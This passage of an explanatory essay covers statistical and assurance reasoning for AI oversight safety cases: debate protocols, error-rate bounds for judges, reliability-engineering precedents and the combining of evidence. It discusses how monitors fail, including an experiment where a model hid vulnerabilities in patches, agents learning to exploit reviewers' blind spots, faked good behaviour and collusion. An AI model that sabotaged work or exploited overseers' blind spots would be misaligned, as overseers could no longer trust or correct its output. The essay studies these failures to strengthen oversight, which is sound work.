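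The protocol assumes stability. Its guarantee covers only claims for which an honest prover can find an argument whose conclusion does not change when the estimates shift slightly. If the estimates had been 99 per cent instead of 95, the chance that all twenty steps hold would be 82 per cent, and the judge would accept the result. Someone would have to check a great many steps to tell those two estimates apart, and an honest prover with a true claim faces the same difficulty if its argument is this sensitive to the estimates. Nobody knows how much AI research can be supported by stable arguments. The stability assumption is one of the two claims for which Buhl and colleagues offer no evidence in their safety case sketch.

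In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran what they describe as the first end-to-end test of the protocol with trained agents, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions but still report what their subtitle calls "incentive misalignment". The result shows that matching those assumptions on paper may not be enough to prevent misalignment, though one test of one implementation does not refute the theory.

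### Can a proof replace the tests?

Pfau wanted proofs alongside experiments because experiments cannot cover every case in advance. For example, some critics won by writing at length or by changing sides in the last turn, and researchers found those strategies only after training had produced them.

But a proof covers only the game it describes. As in the debate sketch, people must judge the smallest claims accurately and training must come close to the equilibrium. Prover-estimator debate also needs honest provers to have stable arguments, and a company would have to test all three conditions. Developers also add rules to make training work, such as DeepMind's word limit, and each addition may take the training outside the conditions of the proof.

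A proof can't replace robustness tests, but it can change what they need to cover. Without a proof, the company has to ask whether its reviewers would resist any argument a trained agent might produce, which no finite test can settle. A proof could let the company concentrate on whether the reviewers are accurate on small claims, whether they remain accurate when the prover chooses which claims to send them, and whether more training still produces better strategies.

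### Writing the claim

The result from Kenton and colleagues would support roughly the claim that a judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer with a critic than without one when researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using eight votes from a frozen Flash Lite judge and critiques of at most 150 words. Each of those conditions limits the claim, and the experiment with the weakened judge shows that changing one of them can undo much of the benefit.

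The length of training is the easiest condition to overlook. A judge that has withstood 500 rounds may fail in the next 500, because a rare exploit can go unnoticed until training makes it common. In the doubling example, if only one flawed program in 10,000 had contained the missed kind of flaw at the start, a test that stopped after seven rounds would have looked successful, with reviewers approving 1 per cent of flawed programs, but they would have approved 62 per cent after fourteen.

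Engineers deal with this by testing a component until it breaks and then using others like it well below that point. The company could similarly train a copy of its agent harder and longer than the real one, on programs whose correct verdicts it knew, and watch for when the company's judge began to approve more flawed work. If that happened after 400 rounds, the company might allow the real agent 200. The margin would still be a guess, because the copy might not find an exploit that the real agent would. Since training continues throughout deployment in the debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the real agent would eventually use up its 200 rounds. The company would have to keep a copy ahead of it and stop training the real agent whenever the copy's test was out of date.

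## How much statistical confidence the samples can give

A test on a copy of the agent may show when the company's judge begins to fail under training. The company still has to estimate how often the judge is wrong before then, and it can only do so from a limited number of programs.

### A significant gain and a low error rate

Suppose judges are right on 700 of 1,000 tasks without a debate and on 760 of another 1,000 with one. If debate made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only two or three times in a thousand, so a researcher can report that debate beats the baseline with p below 0.01. But the judges were still wrong on 24 per cent of the tasks with debate, and the strongest claim the sample supports is that their error rate is at most about 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

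A safety case needs a claim of that last kind, that the error rate is at most ε with a stated confidence. More data can strengthen the evidence for a gain, but it doesn't lower the error rate. With 100,000 tasks in each group, the p-value would be tiny, but the upper bound on the error rate would still be just above 24 per cent. A protocol can also have a low error rate without a significant gain. If two protocols each made no errors in 3,000 tasks, neither would show a gain over the other, but a developer could claim an error rate of at most 0.1 per cent for both.

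In the reviewers' trial, the critic cut the number of flawed programs approved from 60 in 250 to 12 in 250. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a million trials. However, the data are also consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 8 per cent when reviewers use the critic.

### When a trial finds no errors

The simplest bound comes from a trial without a single error. If the true error rate is ε and the cases are independent, the chance that all n cases are free of errors is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The bound is the value of ε at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

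(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so

ε ≈ 3/n.

Here, 95 per cent confidence means that if the error rate were higher than this bound, a clean trial would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this particular system's error rate is below the bound.

The debate experiments on grid puzzles used 120 tasks. If a judge had made no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate would have been about 2.5 per cent. The study comparing human and AI judges collected 507 human judgements. If all of them had been right, the bound would have been 0.6 per cent. To show that a system errs at most once in 10,000 cases, a developer needs about 30,000 independent cases without an error. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical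 Software*, give the same figure for safety software, and 46,000 for 99 per cent confidence.

Engineers do run tests like this. For the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, they put the main protection system's software through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that it would fail on at most one demand in 1,000.

A system has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If the target is one error in 10,000 cases, a system that errs once in 20,000 meets it, but would get through 30,000 cases without an error only 22 per cent of the time. A system that errs once in 100,000 would do so 74 per cent of the time.

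At six cents a debate, a model judge could assess 30,000 programs for $1,800. But if engineers need two weeks to establish the correct verdict on each program, establishing all 30,000 verdicts would take more than 1,100 years of work.

### When a trial finds some errors

Real oversight experiments contain errors. If an experiment has k errors in n cases, the bound is the value of ε at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is 5 per cent. When errors are rare, the bound for a given k is again about a fixed number divided by n.

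| Errors observed | Bound (95% confidence) | Bound with 250 cases | Cases needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.2% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.9% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.5% | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 4.2% | 105,000 |
| 12 | 19.4/n | 7.8% | 194,000 |

The sample size n should count only the cases in which the error could have occurred. Claude Opus 4.5 judged debates on 119 puzzles, but only 47 of the solutions were wrong, and it approved 22 of those. The upper bound on the rate at which it approves wrong solutions is therefore about 60 per cent. Even if it had rejected all 47, the bound would have been about 6 per cent.

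The developer also has to fix the number of cases in advance. A system whose error rate is exactly at the limit passes a clean-trial test one time in twenty. If the developer may start again after every failure, that system has a 40 per cent chance of passing within ten attempts.

If a system is repaired after an error, the cases it handled before the repair can't be counted as evidence for the repaired version. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that engineers gain confidence in the repaired program only by running it for a long time. Retraining can change an agent in many places at once, so a cautious company would restart its count after each retraining.

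### Samples that are smaller than they look

The reviewers' 250 flawed programs might come from only 25 research jobs, ten from each. Programs from one job share a style and a subject, so a reviewer who misreads one is more likely to misread the others. Statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. Dividing n by D gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.2, D is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, and the 250 programs carry about as much information as 89 independent ones. A clean trial would then give a bound of 3.4 per cent instead of 1.2.

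Correlated errors reduce the effective sample size more when many people judge a few questions. If 507 judgements covered just ten questions, a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between errors on the same question would make them as informative as about 85 independent judgements. A trial without errors can't show how errors cluster, so the developer has to assume a value for ρ or take one from another trial.

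A faulty answer key does a different kind of damage. Ladkin and Littlewood require that testers detect every failure and raise no false alarms, which few answer keys allow. When a judge is wrong, either the judge disagrees with the key or the key is wrong too, and so

judge's error rate ≤ rate of disagreement with the key + error rate of the key.

Suppose a judge agrees with the key on all 30,000 cases, but the key is wrong on 0.5 per cent of them. The bound is then about 0.51 per cent, roughly fifty times what it would be if the key were entirely correct, and a larger sample would hardly lower it. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes a similar problem in software testing. Fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical, so doubts about the test oracle, the mechanism that decides whether each output was correct, now matter more.

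The guarantee in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also adds the measured rates of two kinds of checking error. If a company tested for each kind on 300 cases and found no errors, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that each rate is below 1 per cent. The bound on their sum would be 2 per cent, but the company's confidence that both bounds hold could be as low as 90 per cent.

Developers can also mislead themselves by trying many protocols and reporting the best. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on 60 cases each, and every version has a true error rate of 5 per cent. Each version has a 4.6 per cent chance of making no errors, so there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one version will make none. The team could report only that version, with an upper bound of 3/60, or 5 per cent, on its error rate, and readers would trust the stated 95 per cent confidence.

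The correction is cheap if the team admits how many versions it tried. Dividing the 5 per cent allowance among M versions changes the bound for a clean trial to

ε ≈ (3 + ln M)/n.

For 20 versions the bound is 6/n, so the team needs twice as many cases to reach the same bound. Alternatively, it could test only the best version on a fresh sample and use the ordinary 3/n.

The correction grows when a team looks at the score, changes the protocol and tests it again on the same cases, as Anthropic's agents did during their 800 hours of work. Each score influences what the team tries next, so M has to include the versions the team might have reached as well as those it tried. If the team learns only "better" or "worse" after each of 20 attempts, it could have ended up with any of 2²⁰, or about a million, final protocols, and the worst-case bound is about 17/n. A developer can avoid this correction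 by leaving part of the test set unused until the protocol is final, then testing on that part once.

### Cases from elsewhere

All of these bounds assume that cases in deployment follow the same distribution as those in the trial. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution is not enough. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a hidden maintenance mode, in which it no longer performs its critical function. Records of past use usually don't contain this combination, because nobody counts maintenance as use. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the records.

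The damage to the bound is easy to calculate. If a share q of the deployment's cases is of a kind absent from the trial, nothing in the trial rules out an error on every one of them, and the bound becomes

(1 − q)ε + q.

If 30,000 sampled cases are clean and 1 per cent of programs are of a new kind, the bound is 1.01 per cent. Testing 100 times as many programs of the old kind would not bring it below 1 per cent. The company would do better to identify the new programs and sample those. For an agent in training, the share of new programs, q, may start near zero and grow as the agent changes what it writes. The company would therefore need to take a fresh sample of recent work from time to time.

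### What older assurance fields concluded

People who certify aircraft and reactors encountered these limits decades ago. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini began from the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They did not consider this too strict, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

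They then asked what a long run without failures can show. Someone who begins with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, should give it this chance of surviving another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion. An observer who will test for only 1,000 hours, but wants even odds that the system will survive a million, must almost believe before the test starts that it will.

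Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A company that corrects its judge after each mistake should expect similarly diminishing gains.

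In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long such testing would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a system allowed to fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait about 114 years.

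They also considered getting round the problem by having three teams write the same program and letting the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But testers can establish independence only by measuring how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A company that multiplies the error rates of three critics is also assuming that their errors are independent.

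Butler and Finelli found neither option appealing, but concluded that engineers must either accept lower reliability requirements or stop claiming that experiments can show that a system meets high ones.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets targets at four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A glossary by the software company itemis lists the targets for functions that act rarely and on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and for those that run all the time. The last column below applies the 3/n rule to the upper limit for on-demand functions.

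| Level | Failures per demand | Failures per hour | Clean demands needed (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 |

A judge that approves one flawed program in five would not meet even SIL 1. The reviewers working with the critic would meet it if the trial was representative, because the upper bound on their miss rate is 7.8 per cent.

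Experts disagree about whether the figures apply to software. According to itemis, the figures cover random hardware failures, and the standard also sets requirements for how developers work because nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to design mistakes. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that software carrying out a safety function inherits the function's target. They think developers should routinely demonstrate that the software meets it, though they know of very few who have. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of the standard still had not agreed on what they could claim after following the practices for a given level.

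The 2011 article also responds to engineers who reject such probabilities because they tempt people to delude themselves, and who want better practices instead. To argue that one set of practices gives better assurance than another, these engineers would have to say how often accidents follow from each, and that is a claim about probabilities. The same reply applies to oversight, because a company that declines to estimate how often its reviewers err still acts on a guess about that rate.

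### Counting evidence from before the test

Testing is rarely the only evidence, and conservative Bayesian inference can take the other evidence into account without overstating it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a method in which an assessor states only those beliefs about the failure rate that earlier evidence can justify. Many prior distributions fit these beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

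Suppose the company wants to show a miss rate of at most 1 per cent, and has good reasons to be 90 per cent sure, before any trial, that the rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent. The least favourable prior puts 90 per cent of the belief at exactly 0.1 per cent and the other 10 per cent just above 1 per cent. After n clean cases, confidence in the claim is

0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ).

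With its earlier evidence, the company reaches 95 per cent confidence after 83 cases, compared with 300 under the 3/n rule. If that evidence had made it only 70 per cent sure, it would need 232 cases. At 50 per cent it would need 326, so the earlier evidence would not have reduced the number of cases.

The method therefore depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n earlier uses. Someone with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would give 92 per cent. There is no record of debate keeping a superhuman system's errors rare in deployment, so n is zero and the formula gives 50 per cent.

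A series of tests without failures can even lower confidence in a system if the test results may depend on one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the earlier evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence must eventually fall as successes accumulate. A very long series of successes is also consistent with a system that is slightly less reliable than the target and whose successes tend to come in long runs.

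Littlewood and Strigini preferred to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. Similarly, a company could have engineers rebuild every result on which a safety decision depends. The judge would then need to be right only often enough to keep the agent's other work useful. The 2011 article adds that accepting a lower requirement is a social and political decision about risk, and that nobody should present it as a technical finding.

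### Conformal guarantees

Researchers have begun to apply conformal prediction, a newer set of statistical tools, to AI judges. It requires no model of how errors arise. Suppose the company's checker gives each program a suspicion score, and engineers have identified 99 flawed programs. The company flags every new program that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest of the 99. If the next flawed program is interchangeable with those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and the checker will miss it only if it takes one of the lowest ten. The chance of a miss is therefore 10 per cent, however good or bad the scores are.

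*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) states that the guarantee holds for samples of any size and any distribution, provided that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. An agent that learns to write programs with low suspicion scores breaks this condition. The company would still need 9,999 known flawed programs to get the chance of a miss down to one in 10,000. That is fewer than 30,000 because the guarantee is an average over all the samples the company might have drawn, and an unlucky sample can leave a higher chance of a miss.

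*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) warns against treating the average as confidence about a single case, and says the method cannot correct systematic bias in the human labels. A guarantee may also be true but nearly useless. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), AI judges graded texts, and conformal prediction turned each grade into a set of possible grades. The sets met their targets for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, but for fluency and consistency they contained between 4.5 and 5 grades on average, almost the whole scale. The company's checker could likewise meet its target by flagging nearly every program.

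Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the assumption of exchangeability. In their method, an agent proposes several actions, and weaker overseers score how far each one departs from a safe fallback. The system picks the action with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × concern.

After each action, the method receives feedback on whether harm occurred. It raises λ if there was harm and lowers it slightly if there was not. With a target harm rate of 5 per cent, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 safe ones lower it. The long-run rate of harm therefore cannot stay above the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

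They tested this on 300 software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and half the time it was instructed to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the patch and four random files. With a target of 5 per cent, the system accepted sabotaged patches for 5.0 per cent of the problems. It solved 14.3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent when it always took the simplest patch. Without oversight, it solved 29 per cent but accepted sabotage 55 per cent of the time.

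The guarantee assumes that the fallback is harmless and that the system finds out whether each action did harm. A safety case would have to support both assumptions. In the experiment, the researchers knew which patches they had sabotaged. If a company discovered only half of the harmful actions, the method would hold the rate of discovered harm at 5 per cent, but the true rate would be 10 per cent. Overman and Bayati show that random noise or a limited delay in this feedback has little effect on the guarantee, but their finding does not cover harm that the system consistently misses.

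Their bound also includes an allowance for extra harm while λ adjusts, divided by the number of actions. If that allowance were 11 harmful actions, it would add 3.7 percentage points over 300 actions, and the agent would have to take more than 110,000 actions before the allowance added less than one in 10,000. They say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

### From an error rate to damage

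Suppose the company checks 507 randomly chosen actions by its agent and finds no errors. The error rate is then at most 0.6 per cent, so the agent could make up to 1,200 errors over 100 jobs of 2,000 actions each.

If errors fall at random, the expected damage is the number of errors multiplied by the average damage per error. At ten minutes of extra work per error, the company would lose 200 hours. Suppose that 20 of the 200,000 actions are critical, for instance because they determine which results count in a safety evaluation. The expected number of errors among those 20 is 0.12, and the chance of at least one is about 11 per cent.

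If the agent chooses where to err, the average no longer matters, and the damage is the sum of the 1,200 worst errors available. Those errors could include all 20 critical actions. To keep the expected number of errors across the deployment below one, the company would need an error rate under one in 200,000, and showing that would take about 600,000 cases with no errors.

Limiting the damage errors can do requires less sampling. If it takes 40 errors within a job to ruin its result, 1,200 errors could ruin at most 30 jobs. If the errors must also be spread evenly across jobs, each job contains about 12 and none is ruined. But a sample of single actions does not show how errors are distributed among jobs, so the company would have to check whole jobs. Finding fewer than 40 errors in each of 100 jobs would show only that at most 3 per cent of jobs reach 40.

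## Combining oversight results with each other and with other evidence

No laboratory result on oversight is strong enough to support a safety case alone. Buhl and colleagues hoped that several independent arguments, each with flaws, might together make a decent safety case. Whether they do depends on how the arguments are combined. In a chain, every premise must be true, so each added premise is another way for the argument to fail. Separate "legs" are arguments that each support the whole conclusion, so only one of them needs to be sound.

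The argument from a laboratory gain to a safe deployment needs all five premises to hold, so good evidence for one cannot make up for a weakness in another.

### How doubt adds up in a chain

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated how much confidence a chain requires. They used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and deal with its defeaters. They then give each of the lowest claims a probability, which is their degree of belief that it is true, and work up to the top claim.

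The example was part of the cyber-misuse template by Goemans and colleagues. Its conclusion is that if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appeared, the company would detect it and take its system offline within seven days. This depends on three claims: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would update the safety case within five more, and the company would switch the system off within another day. Each claim needs evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. A further side-claim connects the three claims to the conclusion, which makes seven components.

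Assurance 2.0 offered two rules for combining them. The product rule multiplies the confidences, so for 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, equal confidence p in each component has to satisfy

p⁷ = 0.95, which gives p ≈ 99.3 per cent.

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence. Confidence of 95 per cent in the conclusion leaves five percentage points of doubt to divide among seven components, or about 0.7 points each, so each component again needs 99.3 per cent confidence. The rules diverge when confidence is lower. With illustrative figures of 60 to 90 per cent for the three pieces of evidence, the product rule gave an overall confidence of about a fifth and the sum-of-doubts rule gave zero.

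The product rule assumes that the components are independent. The sum of doubts is valid without that assumption, because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett, Fox and colleagues nevertheless list the assumption for both.

For an oversight argument with 90 per cent confidence in each of its five premises, the rules give

product: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

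sum of doubts: 1 − 5 × 0.1 = at least 50 per cent.

The true figure could be as high as 90 per cent if the premises were either all true or all false. To reach 95 per cent under either rule, the company would need about 99 per cent confidence in each premise.

In practice, the company's confidence would differ between premises. It might be 99 per cent sure that the experiment measured better judgement, 60 per cent sure that the effect holds in deployment, 50 per cent sure that it survives training, and 95 and 90 per cent sure of the last two premises. The product is then 25 per cent. Further replications that made the first premise certain would add about a quarter of a percentage point, whereas evidence that raised the third from 50 to 80 per cent would bring the product to 41 per cent.

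### What the calculation leaves out

Barrett, Fox and colleagues caution that their result applies only to arguments in which every claim is necessary and independent of the others. Independence was doubtful even in their example, since monitoring, revision and shutdown might share a budget and a team. They also point out that every added claim lowers the product, which penalises thorough authors. If the company left the premise about training out of its argument, the product would rise from 59 to 66 per cent, but the agent would be no safer.

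The probabilities are also hard to obtain. The paper proposes one way to make them reproducible, which is to use language models in place of the experts in the Delphi method, a structured procedure for collecting expert estimates. But a panel of models can make the same mistake every time. The paper leaves open whether anyone can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require.

A developer can gain confidence by making a weaker claim. If it claims that reviewers miss at most 8 per cent of flawed programs instead of 5 per cent, it will be surer of the bound but less sure that the deployment can tolerate that many misses. Some of the doubt therefore only moves from the fourth premise to the fifth.

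In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew their general recommendation of both rules. The rules give very low figures for large arguments and take almost no account of why a claim has several parts. Bloomfield and Rushby's replacement starts from how the parts relate to each other. The table shows their results for three claims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

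| How the three claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how their doubts are related | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the ones before it (89% and 95% for the later two, given the earlier ones) | Product of conditional confidences | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the possible problems | Average | 85% |
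| Each supports the whole conclusion, but the weaker ones add nothing new | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, with independent doubts | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three figures can therefore give a combined figure of anything from 55 to 99.7 per cent, depending on which row is used. A developer who reports a combined figure has to justify the choice of row as carefully as the three figures themselves.

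When Bloomfield and Rushby reanalysed the cyber-misuse example, they concluded that the product rule was exact there, because each step was already conditional on the success of the previous one. The company could phrase its oversight premises the same way, by asking how likely the gain is to hold in deployment if it is real, and how likely it is to survive training if it holds in deployment. If each answer is 90 per cent, the 59 per cent figure no longer depends on the premises being independent.

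Their averaging rule needs care in a safety case because it gives 90 per cent when the company is certain about nine-tenths of the possible problems and has no evidence about the rest. That result would provide little reassurance if the remaining tenth were sabotage.

### A second leg

Engineers have long supported a single claim with more than one argument, each called a "leg". *Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) examines how diversity between the legs affects confidence in the claim. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a two-legged case mathematically.

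The case concerned a safety system that should fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In the testing leg, the system handled 4,602 test demands without a recorded failure. This leg depends on a correct test oracle. The verification leg checked that the program met its specification, so it depends on the specification being right. Under one set of beliefs, either leg alone left a 12 per cent doubt about the claim. Combining them reduced the doubt to 4.5 per cent, a large improvement, but multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4 per cent.

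Doubts about the specification and the oracle are related because engineers who write the oracle work from the specification and may copy its mistakes. In another calculation, Littlewood and Wright gave the specification a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the oracle was right whenever the specification was wrong, the remaining doubt was 0.02 per cent. If the oracle was wrong whenever the specification was, the doubt was 9.8 per cent, more than 400 times as much.

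The effect is easy to reproduce for oversight. Suppose the company has run two trials of its reviewers, and there is a 10 per cent chance that each trial fails to support its conclusion. If those chances are independent, both fail 1 per cent of the time. But suppose both trials used planted flaws, and there is a 6 per cent chance that planted flaws are nothing like the agent's own, in which case both trials fail together. Each trial then has a further 4.3 per cent chance of failing for reasons of its own, and the combined doubt is

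0.06 + 0.94 × 0.043² ≈ 6.2 per cent.

A third trial with planted flaws would lower the remaining doubt to 6.0 per cent, and more trials of this kind could never bring it below 6 per cent. If the company instead studied how well planted flaws match real ones, and this halved the doubt that the trials share, two trials would leave 3.2 per cent.

Uncertainty about whether two sources of evidence are independent also affects how much confidence they give together. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, software testing gives 95 per cent confidence and automated analysis of the code gives 90 per cent, for a combined 99.5 per cent if they are independent. The assessor is only 90 per cent sure that they are diverse enough, so the method multiplies the combined figure by 0.9 to get 89.5 per cent, which is less than testing alone gave. This seems too low, because testing would still give 95 per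 cent confidence even if the code analysis added nothing. Averaging 99.5 and 95 per cent, with weights of 90 and 10 per cent, gives about 99 per cent.

A second leg of an argument can nevertheless lower confidence for a good reason. In one example from Littlewood and Wright, testing alone raised confidence from 80 to 99.96 per cent and verification alone raised it to 96.6, but together they raised it to only 96.7. In their model, a program always passes verification against a wrong specification but seldom passes against a correct one. Passing verification therefore raised the chance that the specification was wrong from 0.04 to 3.7 per cent. Littlewood and Wright chose the beliefs in this example to see what was possible, and they leave open whether real experts would ever hold them.

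Similarly, the critic model at the reviewers' company might raise no objection to 500 programs in a row because the agent is writing excellent code or because the critic has stopped working. The more flaws the company had expected, the more it should suspect the critic.

### Two oversight experiments as two legs

Suppose the company adds a separate debate experiment to its trial with a critic, and has 90 per cent confidence in each premise of both arguments and 59 per cent confidence in each argument as a whole. If the arguments shared no premises, the chance that both fail would be 0.41², or 17 per cent, so the company could be 83 per cent confident that at least one holds.

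They do share premises, however. Whether the deployment tolerates a given rate of errors has nothing to do with the protocol that produced the rate. Both experiments may also have used short tasks with answer keys, and neither may have trained a system against its judge. If the arguments share the premises about transfer, training and tolerance, and differ only in how they measured judgement and bounded the error rate, confidence is

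0.9³ × (1 − 0.19²) ≈ 70 per cent.

Here 0.19 is the chance that at least one of a chain's two separate premises is false. Adding any number of similar experiments could not raise the total above 0.9³, or 73 per cent.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding a judge is an easier way to add a line of evidence. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small language models could judge whether solutions to mathematics, science and general-reasoning questions were correct. Each model gave 64,824 verdicts per setting, and the best, Phi-4, was right 89.55 per cent of the time. The study then took majority votes from all ten possible three-judge panels of the five best models. The best panel was right 89.61 per cent of the time, an improvement over Phi-4 alone that was smaller than the sampling error. The worst panel was right 88.82 per cent of the time, which was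 less often than Phi-4 alone.

If three judges each erred 10.5 per cent of the time and did so independently, their majority would be wrong on only 3.1 per cent of the questions. Laddha and colleagues explain the missing gain by saying that the top judges share most of their mistakes. For K judges with error rate ε and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the variance in the panel's average error is

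ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the average of three judges has a third of the variance of a single judge. This benefit disappears as ρ approaches 1. Asking one model five times, as Yang and colleagues did, is close to the ρ = 1 case.

Some of the judges' shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key, since the researchers acknowledge that their automatic scoring may misclassify a few answers. The judges also received the reference answer, so their task was much easier than the reviewer's. The result is a reason for caution about relying on the number of judges, but their mistakes could be more or less correlated on research code.

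Discussion did not help these models either. When three agents criticised one another's verdicts and revised their own, the best group was right 87.04 per cent of the time, compared with 87.81 per cent for the same model alone. The best group of different models scored 3.3 points lower than its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a correct agent can change its answer when another agent is confidently wrong. All the agents had the task of finding the right verdict, so this result is not evidence about debates in which two systems argue opposite sides.

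Panels are expected to gain more if their members fail on different questions, but selecting such members requires knowing which answers are wrong. A company knows this when it has planted the flaws itself. Suppose each of two critics misses 25 of 250 flawed programs, and engineers investigate whenever either critic objects. If the misses are independent, both critics will miss the same two or three programs, about 1 per cent. If they have 20 misses in common, both will miss 8 per cent, and the second critic will catch only five of the programs the first missed. The company should therefore report how many flaws both critics missed, as well as each critic's accuracy.

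### Techniques that fail under the same conditions

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about whole alignment techniques. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, using all ten is no safer than using one. Dung and Mai considered seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. These are their assessments of two oversight methods and of representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

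| Condition | Debate | Weak-to-strong training | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay much for safety | Unclear | Not a problem | Not a problem |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | Not a problem |
| Systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Not a problem | May fail | May fail |
| AI systems collude | May fail | May fail | Not a problem |
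| Training on a narrow task causes wide misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | Not a problem |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | Not a problem |
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | May fail | May fail | May fail |

All five conditions that may defeat debate may also defeat weak-to-strong training, so if the company already relied on debate, adding weak-to-strong training would not protect it against any of them. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two.

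The two researchers based these assessments on reasoning rather than experiments and call them highly exploratory. Two methods that share a condition may not always fail together, since each may still work some of the time. The favourable entry for debate also relies on theorems about honest strategies, and a system that fakes good behaviour might prevent training from reaching the equilibrium those theorems require. If so, debate and representation engineering would share a second condition.

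### Evidence that does not depend on the judge

The company can check how independent another piece of evidence is by imagining that one of its oversight premises is false and asking whether that evidence would have come out differently. For example, if the agent has learned to exploit a blind spot in the reviewers, another trial on the old programs would still look good. A second critic trained on much the same text might share the blind spot, and the reviewers would be just as confident as if they had none.

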